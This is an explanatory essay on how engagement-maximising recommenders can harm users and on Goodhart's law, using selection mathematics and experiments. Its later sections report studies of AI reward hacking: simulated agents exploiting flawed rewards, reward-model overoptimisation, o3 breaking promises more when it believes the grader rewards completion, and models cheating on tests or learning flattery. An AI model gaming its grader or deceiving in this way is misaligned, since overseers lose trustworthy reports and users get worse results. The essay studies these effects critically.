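| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.896 | 13.6 | (user has quit) | 0 |

When the average session grows from five items to six, utility falls by a fifth in one version and rises by a fifth in the other. The session lengths are identical until one of the users quits, so a platform that looks only at session length can't tell which kind of user it has.

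In both versions, the feed that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of zero. The platform keeps lengthening sessions until the app is barely worth opening, and one more improvement makes the user quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Engagement rises steadily and then suddenly vanishes, with no earlier sign of trouble in the platform's session data.

Moreishness isn't always bad, though. If value rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of moreishness, the user does best at

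$$p^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{W(1-q)}{\alpha}},$$

which is 0.5 when $\alpha = 0.8$. At that point one item in six is unwanted, but removing all moreishness would reduce utility from 6 to 5. If $\alpha$ were below 0.2, the user would be best off with none.

The platform could also lengthen sessions by raising the span. With no moreishness, increasing $q$ from 0.8 to 5/6 lengthens the average session from five items to six and raises utility from 5 to 6. Any further increase in span raises utility more. So a more capable recommender with the same objective can help users steadily, harm them steadily, or help them up to a point and then harm them, depending on what makes the additional content engaging.

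### Can users end up worse off than with no recommender?

In this model, a more capable recommender can be much worse for users than an earlier one, but it can't be worse than not using a recommender at all. Utility is measured relative to the outside option, and a user's reflective self stays away whenever the expected total is negative.

That reassurance depends on users correctly estimating what a visit will be like. Suppose a user in the first version believes $p$ is 0.5 when it is 0.9. They open the app expecting a utility of 4 and get $5 - 9 = -4$. People may learn from such visits, but if the feed becomes more moreish every few months, their estimates may always be out of date. Some sessions also begin without a decision to visit, as when a friend sends a link to a video.

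Kleinberg and colleagues also model users as static. They distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes what people enjoy later, and leave habit formation for future work. They assume every item in a session comes from the same distribution, but a real recommender can respond within the session, for instance by saving its most gripping video for when the user seems about to leave. That would make the unwanted phase longer than the formula implies.

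The basic model assumes that the reflective self loses interest all at once, but this matters less than it might seem. Kleinberg and colleagues also work out a version in which interest fades gradually. In that version, users respond to a more moreish feed by planning to leave earlier. As the feed becomes more moreish, session length rises, falls a little and rises again, while the unwanted part at the end of the session still grows.

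### Two ways for engagement to mislead

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed differs from the best one for the user, the most engaging feed is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. If the engaging feed isn't more moreish, its extra length must come from the phase in which the reflective self is still interested. If that longer phase is worth less in total, each item in it must be worth less.

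The second case involves no loss of self-control. Someone who wants to learn to tile a bathroom may have to watch a long series of padded videos when one short video would have been enough. They want to watch each one, but would have preferred the short video. If $p = 0$, $q$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and $v$ falls from 2 to 1.3, the session doubles to ten items and utility drops from 5 to 3.

A second theorem gives conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless: no content is very moreish, and all of it has about the same value. If $p$ never exceeds $a$, and every $v$ is within $b$ of some typical value $v_0$, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

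$$2b\,T_S + \frac{a(v_0 + b)}{1-a},$$

where $T_S$ is the average session length under the best feed for the user. With $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.05$, $v_0 = 2$ and $T_S = 5$, the loss is at most about 0.7 out of roughly 5. An app for practising English might satisfy these conditions, but a feed that mixes close friends' news with celebrity feuds almost certainly doesn't.

A more capable recommender can also break the conditions, because by searching or generating more posts it may find a feed more moreish than any available before. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a recommender to a party host who can bioengineer the chips.

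The number of suggestions matters as well. When a site shows several thumbnails, any one of them may hook the impulsive self before the reflective self has compared them. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, five thumbnails have a 67% chance between them and ten have an 89% chance. More thumbnails also give the reflective self better options, so some choice is good for users. Maximising engagement tends to produce more choice than is best for them. (It can occasionally produce too little, because users who face a wide choice may become pickier about staying.)

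### What other data could reveal

A platform could ask people whether they were happy with how they spent their time, but checking whether longer sessions get better ratings can be misleading. In the version of the model where value stays at 2, longer sessions go with higher utility as long as $p$ is below 0.8. At exactly 0.8, sessions of every length have the same average utility, and the user has already lost four-fifths of the original benefit. Longer sessions are worse only when $p$ is above 0.8. A better test, which Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest, is whether *changes* to the feed that raise engagement tend to lower people's ratings.

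Asking people how much of their use they regret gives a more direct estimate of moreishness, and researchers have measured unwanted use in the field. Survey answers are imperfect too. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that even a question's wording can influence them.

A fall in visits would also suggest that the feed was becoming less worthwhile. With value fixed at 2, a user quits once the average session exceeds $10/W$ items, where $W$ is the user's outside value. That limit is eight items for someone with an outside value of 1.25 and twenty for someone with an outside value of 0.5. People with better things to do therefore leave first, while the sessions of those who remain keep getting longer. A platform that tracked only its active users would see engagement rise and miss the departures.

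A design change can also serve as a test. Suppose the platform replaces a tenth of the items with a prompt to take a break, which has no value or moreishness and leaves the user's appetite for content unchanged. On the feed with $p = 0.8$ and $v = 2$, the average session shrinks from 9 items to 8.1 and utility rises from 1 to 1.9. On a feed with no moreishness, the same prompts lower utility from 5 to 4.4, because they only interrupt the user. If many people leave as soon as they see a prompt, they probably wanted to leave already.

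### Worthy recommendations that nobody watches

Even if moreish content is the problem, recommending whatever is best for people can fail, because they may not watch it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) illustrates this with a story about one of its authors. The first DVD this author ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long. The author returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

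Their model concerns which item people choose, rather than how long they stay. Each item has an *enrichment* $e$, which is what the user genuinely wants from it, and a *temptation* $t$, which is its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest score

$$\lambda e + (1-\lambda)t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight they give to enrichment. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher $\lambda$, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. In Anwar and colleagues' simulations, $\lambda$ is typically around 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings. The table uses these weights with invented values for three videos and two things the user might do instead.

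| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Popular science video | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| *Instead:* scrolling another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| *Instead:* studying for an exam | 10 | 1 | 3.25 | 7.75 |

Suppose the user would otherwise scroll another app. A recommender that follows ratings suggests the documentary, but the user scrolls the other app instead and gets an enrichment of 1. A recommender that follows clicks suggests cat videos, which the user watches for an enrichment of 2. The popular science video would have given 6, so a weaker click predictor that suggested it by mistake would give this user three times as much enrichment as a perfect one. Showing all three options doesn't help, because the user picks the cat videos.

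If the user would otherwise be studying, the best suggestion is the documentary, because the user ignores it, goes back to studying and gets an enrichment of 10. Either of the other videos would have kept the user from studying. So whether an engaging recommendation helps depends on what it displaces as well as on why it is engaging.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item $i$ with the highest value of

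$$\Pr(\text{user picks } i)\, e_i + \big[1 - \Pr(\text{user picks } i)\big]\, \bar e_{\text{out}},$$

where $\bar e_{\text{out}}$ is the average enrichment of the outside options. (This simple form assumes that an outside option's enrichment is unrelated to how strongly it attracts the user.) The rule looks only one round ahead, so a longer planning horizon would add nothing. That result depends on tastes staying fixed, which is exactly what the argument about preference shifts denies.

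The proof also assumes that the platform knows every item's enrichment and temptation, and what alternatives each user tends to have. In practice, the platform would have to estimate temptation from the gap between what people choose and how they rate it, and learn about their alternatives by asking about their lives outside the app. The model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people have consumed a post almost as soon as they see it.

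### What the tests found

Anwar and colleagues first tested their recommender on 1,000 simulated users. It produced more enrichment than recommenders based on ratings, clicks, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate what it didn't know. The click-based recommender did better than the ratings-based one when the outside options were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, because it kept people away from something worse, but it harmed people when the outside options were more enriching, because it kept them from something better.

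They then used MovieLens, a public dataset of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It has no record of which films a recommender offered people or which they passed over, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the recommendations. They sampled users and films, treated each sampled rating as a choice, and counted any film outside the sample as an outside option. They also assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment, not temptation. After estimating how tempting each film was, they simulated 50 rounds of viewing, and their recommender again beat the ratings-based and click-based ones.

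They describe this as proof that the method works with "real items by real users", which goes too far. The ratings came from real people, but the fitted model generated the choices in the test. A strategy designed to be optimal under the model's assumptions should win when the choices follow those assumptions. The test shows that the method can run on a realistic catalogue, with tastes as varied as those of actual film-watchers. It doesn't show that temptation drives their choices, or that following the recommendations would leave them more satisfied.

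### Is the reflective self the authority?

Both models rest on the assumption that the user's considered preferences are the ones that count. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly adopt the reflective self's point of view, and Anwar and colleagues define enrichment as what users genuinely wish to optimise. But someone who laughs at cat videos for an hour and later says he should have watched a documentary may be wrong about which was the better way to spend the evening.

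Choices alone can't settle why content is engaging. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a field experiment in which workers picked free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose just after lunch, even though the delivery time was the same. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but the experiment doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

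Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, warn of a "circularity trap" here. Economists may define a biased choice as one that conflicts with a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that aren't biased. Avoiding this requires evidence other than the choices themselves.

Infante and colleagues go further. They argue that economists who correct people's choices for error assume an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that we have no good reason to believe in such an agent. Fast, automatic thinking evolved first, and slow reflection may have developed mainly to assist it, so reflection alone needn't give a person a complete set of preferences. They imagine a man with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control choosing between cake and fruit. He might know everything about the pleasure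 of one and the health benefits of the other, and still be unable to work out by reasoning which to prefer.

If that is right, a user's considered judgement may not rank many pairs of posts, in which case a feed cannot rank them correctly or incorrectly. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the idea of correcting preferences without relying on the inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. This makes the idea less mysterious, but incoherent attitudes can usually be made coherent in more than one way.

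Acting on impulse is not always a mistake. *The Inversion Problem* acknowledges that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, especially in familiar situations, and that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Ericson and Laibson make the related point that people who give extra weight to present enjoyment don't necessarily have inconsistent preferences or want anyone to restrain them.

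The two-selves model can account for some of this. Suppose that each unwanted item gives real pleasure worth $k$, instead of nothing. With $v$ fixed at 2, utility becomes $5 - (1-k)\,p/(1-p)$. If $k$ is 0.5, the longest session the original user would tolerate, ten items, is worth 2.5 instead of 0, which is still only half of what the user gets from a feed with no moreishness. Increasing moreishness stops being harmful only when $k$ reaches 1, when the extra scrolling is as good as whatever the user would otherwise be doing. So we can give impulsive pleasure considerable weight and still conclude that the more capable recommender is worse.

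Bernheim and Taubinsky prefer to ask whether people correctly understand their options and the consequences. By this standard, someone who expects to spend ten minutes on an app and stays for an hour has made a mistake, whichever self we favour. But the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model foresees the unwanted items and opens the app anyway, because the visit is still worthwhile overall. The harm in the table might therefore not count as a mistake by this standard.

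Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that any recommender must serve one self or the other. They suggest letting people choose at the outset between an engagement-based recommender and one that aims at enrichment, and predict that people would always choose enrichment, because the reflective self would be choosing. This defence is weaker than it looks, because the snack experiment found that the time of choosing can change the choice. Asking people in a reflective moment therefore partly determines the answer, though it still leaves the decision to them. Neither model includes the indirect approach in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), where users hold back from tempting content to steer the algorithm.

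Infante and colleagues accept that a two-selves model may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app seems rather similar, and their attempts to stop are evidence beyond the scrolling itself. A contented viewer of cat videos provides no such evidence. For cases in between, it could help to run a test that Ludwig and colleagues propose, which gives a small random sample of people more information and some alternative suggestions to see whether they change their choices. A platform could show some users how they spent the past month and offer them a different feed. If most kept the old one, that would be some evidence that it suited them. If many switched and stayed with the new feed, their earlier scrolling was probably a poor guide to what they wanted.

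## Does optimising a fixed objective harder lower the true one?

The arguments so far have depended on what tempts people, how their tastes change and which of their judgements should count. They also share a question that has little to do with people, which is whether pushing an imperfect measure ever higher eventually harms the goal behind it. Researchers can derive mathematical conditions under which it should. They can also test the question on AI systems in simulations, where they know the true objective because they wrote it.

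### Why the size of the rare errors matters

Write the measure as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $M$ is a post's engagement score, $G$ is its real value to the user and $\xi$ is the error. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, a post with score $m$ has an expected value of $m/2$, as in the mild form of Goodhart's law.

The even split comes from how quickly a normal distribution thins out. A score of 6 could combine a value of 3 with an error of 3, or a value of 0 with an error of 6. The first combination is about 8,000 times as likely, because an error of 6 is very rare. An extreme score is therefore good evidence of a good post, so harder selection keeps helping.

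This changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose posts have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every post's error is at least 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds $x$ is $(0.1/x)^3$. The score has a correlation of 0.96 with value, which looks excellent by ordinary standards. The table shows the average value of the posts a system keeps as it becomes more selective.

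| Posts kept | Lowest score kept | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0.50 |
| Top 55% | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Top 15% | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Top 8% | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 560 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 2,700 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 850,000 | 10 | 0.53 |

No post is worth more than 1, so a score of 10 must be nearly all error. Once the lowest score kept, $m$, is above 1.1, the average value of the kept posts is $m/(2m-1)$, which falls towards 0.5 as $m$ rises. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 850,000 posts does hardly better than one that picks at random.

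If the error in a recommender's scores is independent of a post's value, a better post is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above any threshold, however heavy-tailed the error is. Independent errors could therefore make this year's recommender worse than last year's, but not worse than a random feed.

### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify cases like these by how the measure correlates with the goal among the top-scoring options. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero and further optimisation is useless. In the *strong* form, it turns negative and further optimisation does harm.

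They prove that the form of the effect depends on the tail of the error. If the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises and then stays level. With the same goal and a power-law error, as in the table, it rises and then falls. If the goal also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes *more* reliable at its highest values. In Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar's model, value itself has extreme highs for the rare fans of niche items, so a system that searched harder for these users' favourites would be more likely to find them.

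El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of $\rho$, selection can become counterproductive once a system keeps less than a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the options. That fraction is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. For the system in the table, it gives a cutoff of the top 30%, while the best cutoff is the top 8%. But feeds select far more narrowly than either cutoff. X, for example, shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates, which are themselves a tiny share of everything on the platform.

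*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a *benign* form, in which the correlation between score and goal fades among the top options but the goal keeps rising. This happens when the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error. The correlation fades because posts above a very high threshold all have nearly the same score, so differences in score explain little of the difference in their value. In this case, a platform would be wrong to conclude from the fading correlation that its recommender had stopped helping.

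Majka and El-Mhamdi also use "strong" more narrowly, for cases where optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. By their definitions, the table shows the weak form, because average value settles at 0.5 rather than 0.

### When the worst posts have the largest errors

Assuming that the error is independent of the goal is convenient but doubtful for feeds, where the posts with the most inflated scores may also be the least valuable. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore let the error depend on the goal.

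If both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes little. With variances $a$ for the goal and $b$ for the error, and a covariance of $c$, the expected goal among options scoring above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

This still rises with $m$. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that a negative covariance tends to raise the expected goal at a given score. But it also makes high scores rarer, and a recommender picks the highest-scoring post it has. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, lowering $c$ from 0 to $-0.3$ raises the expected goal at a given score by 17%, but lowers the expected goal for the highest-scoring of a thousand posts by 10%.

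With a heavy-tailed error, dependence matters much more. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal has an average of 1 and can't go below 0, and low-value options tend to have the largest errors. The expected goal among options scoring above $m$ is then approximately

$$\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $b$ (no longer a variance) is higher when the error's tail is lighter. If $\eta = 1$ and $b = 3$, options scoring above 10 have an expected value of about 0.01, a hundred times worse than random. If $b = 4$, it is 0.001. So in this example a lighter tail does more damage, because an extreme error is then an even surer sign of a worthless option.

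El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the loss can be unlimited when the measure's error depends on the goal. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so the measure looks equally trustworthy everywhere. Only the error's tail changes, getting heavier as the goal gets worse, so maximising the measure drives the goal towards minus infinity.

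The effect on users therefore depends less on the size of a feed's scoring errors than on which posts have them. A stronger recommender at worst fails to improve what users see if misleading headlines inflate the scores of good and bad articles alike. But if the worst articles rely most on misleading headlines, a strong enough recommender will end up recommending those articles.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender. Its user's preference is an average of an original taste and everything recommended so far. The designers know the original taste but underestimate how easily recommendations shift the user's preference, giving the original taste the weight of 50 recommendations when its true weight is 5. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, estimated and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest estimate, 61,099, delivers a true satisfaction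 of 986, less than 2% of the highest true satisfaction among the versions.

The formula for satisfaction explains much of this. An exact match between taste and recommendation scores 100,000 and a miss of 0.1 scores about 100, so small mistakes in modelling the user produce enormous errors. Real viewers are surely less sensitive to small mismatches. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is not compelling evidence, but it shows how feedback between a feed and its user can produce a heavy tail that nobody deliberately built in.

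### Simulated agents with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic experiments on capability and reward hacking. They used four simulations: cars on a highway, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulations, each flawed in a known way, and trained agents on them by reinforcement learning. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, and also scored every agent on the true reward.

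| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Was the shift sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
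| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk but not cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led larger networks to do worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the change was abrupt. The clearest case involves cars joining a highway from a side road. The true reward increases as commutes get shorter, while the proxy measures average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, networks learned to stop the car they controlled on the side road and never merge. This kept the many cars on the highway moving quickly, which raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped car stuck.

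This was hard to predict from the trend in the smaller networks' scores. The usual check on a measure is whether it correlates with the goal. That check might have worked better here, where the proxy and true rewards were negatively correlated, but in most cases the two were clearly positively correlated even while agents were exploiting the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents without looking at the true reward, by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

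The exceptions are just as informative. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks shot less, but they also flew better, survived longer and collected more points at checkpoints, so greater capability helped on both counts. (Some agents instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

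Pan and colleagues varied three kinds of capability besides size. Letting the highway agents control their acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Giving the COVID agents better information, through more testing, also slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The Riverraid test used the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight. That proxy was harmless when only the size of the network changed, so a proxy that is safe under one kind of improvement may still cause harm under another.

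Two of the five failures also depend on whose objective is the true one. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. They did worse only because the true reward includes a penalty for the political damage of acting before the public can see a problem. The larger diabetes agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure for a patient who cares most about the cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues chose the nine flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often flawed objectives do harm in general.

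### The rise and fall of a reward model

Later in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Chatbot companies train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. Gao and his colleagues tested the effect of training too hard for that score. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The proxies were smaller reward models trained on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

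Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model's answers from where they began. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, $d$. They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The gold score followed

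$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how fast they wear off. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000.

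Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it improves the answer. Independent, normally distributed error can't cause the fall, because it only slows the gains.

A ranker also does best-of-$n$ sampling when it picks the top post out of $n$ candidates. Here $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ grows very slowly with $n$. The next table applies the formula with $\alpha = 1$ and two invented values of $\beta$.

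| Candidates | $d$ | True score if $\beta = 0.2$ | True score if $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 | 2.30 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 | 2.47 |

Searching a billion candidates with the worse proxy gives a lower true score than searching ten, but with the better proxy the true score is still rising at a billion. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and that more training data also helped. So improving the proxy can move the peak in the true score beyond the amount of optimisation being applied, at least over the range they tested.

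Gao and colleagues tested whether more capable systems over-optimise more, and found that they did not. They compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimising both against the same proxy. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same $d$, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. They tested only two sizes, and warn that systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately might behave differently.

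This seems to conflict with the result for the highway agents, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Pan and colleagues compared agents after training, and a small network may have been unable to learn how to exploit the proxy. Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from their starting points. Both the smaller and larger models could write answers that the proxy scored too highly, so extra size made little difference. Here, over-optimisation has an established link only with how hard a system optimises, which is separate from how capable it is.

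*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, so in that respect the weaker models did worse.

### Does reward hacking rise with capability?

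Both 2022 experiments used systems that are primitive by current standards. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) review the work since then in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* and argue that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. They attribute it to reducing complicated human values to a simple score and then searching hard for whatever the score leaves out. They call an eventual fall in quality "a structural guarantee" when a system optimises such a score. That is too strong, since Pan and colleagues found proxies that larger networks optimised without harm, and quality need never fall if the score's errors are normally distributed. The evidence from newer models is also mixed.

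The most striking evidence of a rise comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026). They studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at several points during reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or whatever it believed would earn reward from the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

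Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders at OpenAI who value honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders value. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

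| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further training made o3's behaviour depend much more, in both directions, on what it believed the grader rewarded. When the later version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the earlier one. Whether this greater responsiveness is good or bad therefore depends on what the grader rewards. Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommenders showed a similar pattern, since planning ahead produced the best result with a broad objective but did damage with a narrow one.

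The trend also appeared on average across 14 coding tests of trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though its strength varied between tests. In a separate comparison, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not reproduce the finding. A course project on one model can't overturn the result for o3, and Olmo 3's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter. But the failed replication suggests that this kind of training does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

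### Which traits training favours

A general theory of when such traits spread would be more useful than a list of cases. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a framework for one. The framework is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait rather than its symptoms.

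*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related idea using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form it says that the average level of a trait $s$ changes in one round of selection by

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}},$$

where $w$ is how strongly selection favours each individual and $\bar w$ is its average. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers flatter the user, that these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.5, and that training reproduces answers in proportion to their reward. After one round, 54.5% of answers are flattering. If only 1% had been flattering, the share would have risen to 1.2%, and if none had been, it would have stayed at zero.

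This can happen even when the reward doesn't depend on flattery. In the paper's simplest experiment, the reward depended only on a hidden quality, and the researchers gave some answers an unrelated trait. The trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. The equation closely matched both changes.

Reward-seeking in particular might grow because working out what the grader rewards earns reward on every task, while a trick specific to one task earns it only there. Using a toy mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it is very rare at first. If this holds for real models, the varied training that developers use to make models more broadly capable would also make reward-seeking more likely.

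Other experiments show that developers can influence which traits spread. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including broken ones that invite cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model readily cheated on anything that looked like a graded task but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that a grader would score the answer and made the grader clearly visible.

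By contrast, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered behaviours including reward hacking, deception and flattery. This weakens any claim that reinforcement learning must make models worse. It doesn't show that capability alone makes hacking rarer, because the added training changed the objective.

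Ordinary performance scores may not reveal whether a model is getting better or worse at its true objective. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which language models learned hidden shortcuts, such as copying text that an automatic metric rewards. In some cases, the normal score held steady or improved as the models used the shortcut more often.

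### Systematic or random errors

A misaligned system can fail by reliably pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two by giving models the same task repeatedly. The part of the error that stays the same across attempts is bias, and the part that changes is variance. On all the tasks and frontier models it measured, variance made up a larger share of the error when models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more erratic.

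Random error can make up a larger share of the total even as it shrinks. If bias falls from 8 to 2 and variance from 4 to 3, total error drops from 12 to 5, while variance's share rises from a third to three-fifths. Still, the finding counts against the view that greater capability always turns scattered mistakes into consistent pursuit of a bad objective.

In a feed, scattered mistakes are less worrying than consistent ones. Someone who sees a pointless advert for a second fridge loses a moment, and other users see different pointless adverts. But if a ranker consistently places posts that make people angry slightly higher, the effect adds up across sessions and users. Current rankers don't reason at length before scoring a post, so the result about long reasoning applies more to future recommenders that work as agents.

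### From the laboratory to the feed

The mathematics of selection applies almost unchanged to recommenders, because they pick the top few posts out of thousands. To tell which case applies, a platform would need to know how value relates to engagement among its very highest-scoring posts, including whether the worst posts have the largest errors. Data on typical posts don't show this, and a high overall correlation gives little reassurance, because a correlation of 0.96 was compatible with the first table.

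The curves that Gao and colleagues found apply less well to recommenders than they seem to, because a recommender has two gaps and their experiment has only one. Their proxies differed from the gold model because they had learned it imperfectly from limited data. The equivalent for X is the gap between the predicted chance of a reply and the real one. X can narrow that gap with more data and larger models, which make its recommender more capable.

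More data on replies won't close the other gap, which is between replies and welfare. Gao and colleagues say their experiment leaves out the corresponding gap for chatbots, between what people choose when they compare answers and what they actually want. So neither the decline they found nor the improvement with better reward models shows whether a better predictor of engagement would help or harm users.

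By Gao and colleagues' formula, replacing the reward model $k$ times during optimisation, each time with one trained on fresh judgements, raises the final score by $\beta d \log k$. Platforms constantly retrain their rankers, but on fresh clicks rather than fresh judgements. This corrects a ranker that overestimates how many people will click on celebrity gossip, but not one that recommends gossip people regret clicking on.

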